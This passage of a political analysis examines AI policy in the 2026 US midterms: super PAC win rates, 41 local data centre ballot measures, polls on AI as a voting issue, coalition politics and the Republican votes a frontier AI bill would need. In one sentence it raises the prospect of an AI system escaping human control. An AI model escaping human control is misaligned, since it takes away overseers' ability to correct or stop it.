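| Leading the Future | Backed three Republicans in competitive races | All three lost |
| Public First | Backed four Democrats | All four won |
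| Public First | Backed five Republicans | One won |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". With Public First's support, Wiener won the San Francisco House seat previously held by Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047.

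The populists' record of eleven wins out of eleven counts Jon Husted's defeat in Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Two of Guardrails Alliance's other targets were candidates Leading the Future backed, so their defeats are also counted twice, as wins for one group and losses for the other. Counting each race once leaves twenty. Someone who guessed from party alone that every Democrat had won and every Republican had lost would have been right about eighteen of them. The exceptions were Pete Ricketts, a Republican backed by Public First who won in Nebraska, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat opposed by Guardrails Alliance who lost in Los Angeles. A national swing to the Democrats cannot explain Gomez's defeat, which makes it the most interesting result, but it is only one race.

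Win rates also depend on which races count as competitive. Gage counts three competitive races for Leading the Future, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. Neither includes Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. White shows how safe seats inflate win rates. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. In Ohio, the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he beat Husted.

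A proper test would compare districts that received AI money with similar districts that did not, but nobody seems to have published one. For now, the results mainly show that industry money could not save Republicans in a bad year. That may be enough to change how legislators behave, because a super PAC gets much of its influence from fear of what it might do.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and voted against the industry on 40 of them. Almost half of the measures were in Ohio. Gage, citing the magazine Route Fifty, says the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, but Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two wins.

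The measures varied in strength. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) quotes a report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large developers seeking tax breaks. Other places chose moratoriums, which are temporary bans.

Local measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so 40 out of 41 overstates opposition across the country. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which large majorities in every closely fought Senate state opposed having a data centre in their own community. Most Republicans were opposed too, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

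These campaigns may do more to slow AI than any law yet passed to make it safe. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Democrats who promised to be tough on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

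The obvious weakness of data centre bans is leakage. A company that can't build in one town can build in the next county, and a statewide ban may send it to Texas or the Persian Gulf. If enough computing power leaves the United States, less of it will be subject to American law, and an agreement to limit frontier AI will become harder to enforce. Elon Musk remarked after the election that data centres in space were starting to look appealing.

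### Did AI change anyone's vote?

Polls differ on whether AI was a leading issue in the election or almost nobody's concern. Hashim and colleagues report the first two results below, Reason the third and Gage the fourth.

| Poll (2026) | What voters had to do | Result for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Name the issue most important to their vote, without a list | Under 0.5 percent, joint 19th |
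| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Choose "the most important problem facing the US today" | 3 percent |
| NBC News, October | Choose the most important issue facing the country | 3 percent for AI data centres |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Say how much AI and data centres affected their vote | 56 percent said they were a crucial or major factor |

The exit poll doesn't contradict the October polls. It let people call any number of issues important, so a voter angry about eight things could truthfully call all eight a major factor. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran all scored higher than AI. The October polls made people choose one issue, which better measures what would make them desert their party.

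A small group can still matter in a close race. Each voter who moves from one main party to the other changes the margin by two votes, so:

change in margin = 2 × share of voters who put AI first × fraction of them who switch

If 0.5 percent of voters put AI first and all of them switched to the same side, the margin would move by one percentage point. If 3 percent put it first and a fifth of them switched, it would move by 1.2 points. Either shift could decide a few seats, but most people who feel strongly about AI probably had a preferred party already. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, defends his strategy by saying that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", which is close to how Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League explained Prohibition. Carson cannot yet demonstrate that his voters would switch, as Wheeler could.

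Campaigns behaved as if AI mattered. Hashim and colleagues found that, in almost half of the key races, the House Democrats' campaign committee raised AI and data centres in its public advice to allied groups. An advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. A Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their own links to data centres.

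The evidence on whether any of this worked is mixed. Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) suggests that anger at data centres helped Democrats to a surprise win in southern New Jersey. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a poll for the campaign group Climate Power that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. However, voters can prefer a party on an issue without voting on it. Reason argues that data centres did matter, but acknowledges that Democrats who featured them prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres as well, so that the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Another explanation may be that candidates in difficult districts were the most willing to try a new theme.

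Hashim judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. That seems right on current evidence.

### Wide support and what lies behind it

Americans have told pollsters for years that they want AI regulated. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58 percent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 21 percent that it would go too far. Many Americans support even stronger proposals. In a poll that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64 percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable,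 or that nobody should ever develop it.

People could give such answers without sacrificing anything. Gallup mentioned slower progress in its question but did not ask people whether they would give up a chatbot they use every day or accept a smaller pension because AI shares had fallen. Anti-slavery feeling was widespread in Britain in 1846 too, yet Parliament still voted for cheap slave-grown sugar. Support for regulating AI is broad enough to make opposing it awkward for a politician, but it is much less clear that many voters would punish one who let a bill die in committee.

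People also worry about different things. In August 2025, 71 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. In a YouGov poll that summer, roughly four in ten were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. The main worry about data centres is higher electricity prices, according to Reason. Blackburn revolted over preemption because of concerns about children and singers.

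People whose main concern is an AI catastrophe can work with all these people for a while. A union protecting its members' jobs and a researcher worried about human extinction both want Congress to leave state laws alone. A moratorium on data centres suits them both, along with the family living next to the site. West Indian planters similarly sided with the abolitionists against cheap foreign sugar.

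A broad coalition has many aims, so when a company or a government offers a settlement, politicians can meet the easiest aims first and say they have dealt with AI. If a developer builds its own power station, its neighbours' bills stop rising, but the model it is training is as dangerous as before. Age limits on chatbots would satisfy many parents, and retraining grants might satisfy some unions. None of these would do much about an AI system escaping human control. Kaufmann and Pape's "saintly logroll" works because the moral group accepts nothing except its one aim.

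Safety advocates disagree about their aim, and Hiscott and Hendrycks describe them as still divided after the election between stopping AI development and continuing it carefully. A minister negotiating with Wilberforce knew what would satisfy him, but a senator who wants credit from safety advocates might please half of them and anger the rest.

### The Republican votes a law would need

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block them. The day after the election, Hashim expected Democrats to hold up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House, which would leave them at least four votes short of 60. He thinks Congress will probably pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027. It would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and have narrower preemption of state laws. Such a bill would restore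 roughly what California and New York removed from their bills, and add a good deal more.

President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. By Hashim's figures, that would require at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, if no Democrat defected. Hashim thinks Trump might sign because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who tied his party to the AI industry. This is a reasonable guess, though Trump is hard to predict.

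Republicans therefore hold the pivotal votes, and safety advocates have few reliable allies among them. Public First tried to win allies in both parties, as the Saints had, but four of the five Republicans in Gage's account lost. The one who won, Ricketts, also had nearly $13.5 million in support from the cryptocurrency industry, so he may not feel he owes his seat to people who worry about AI.
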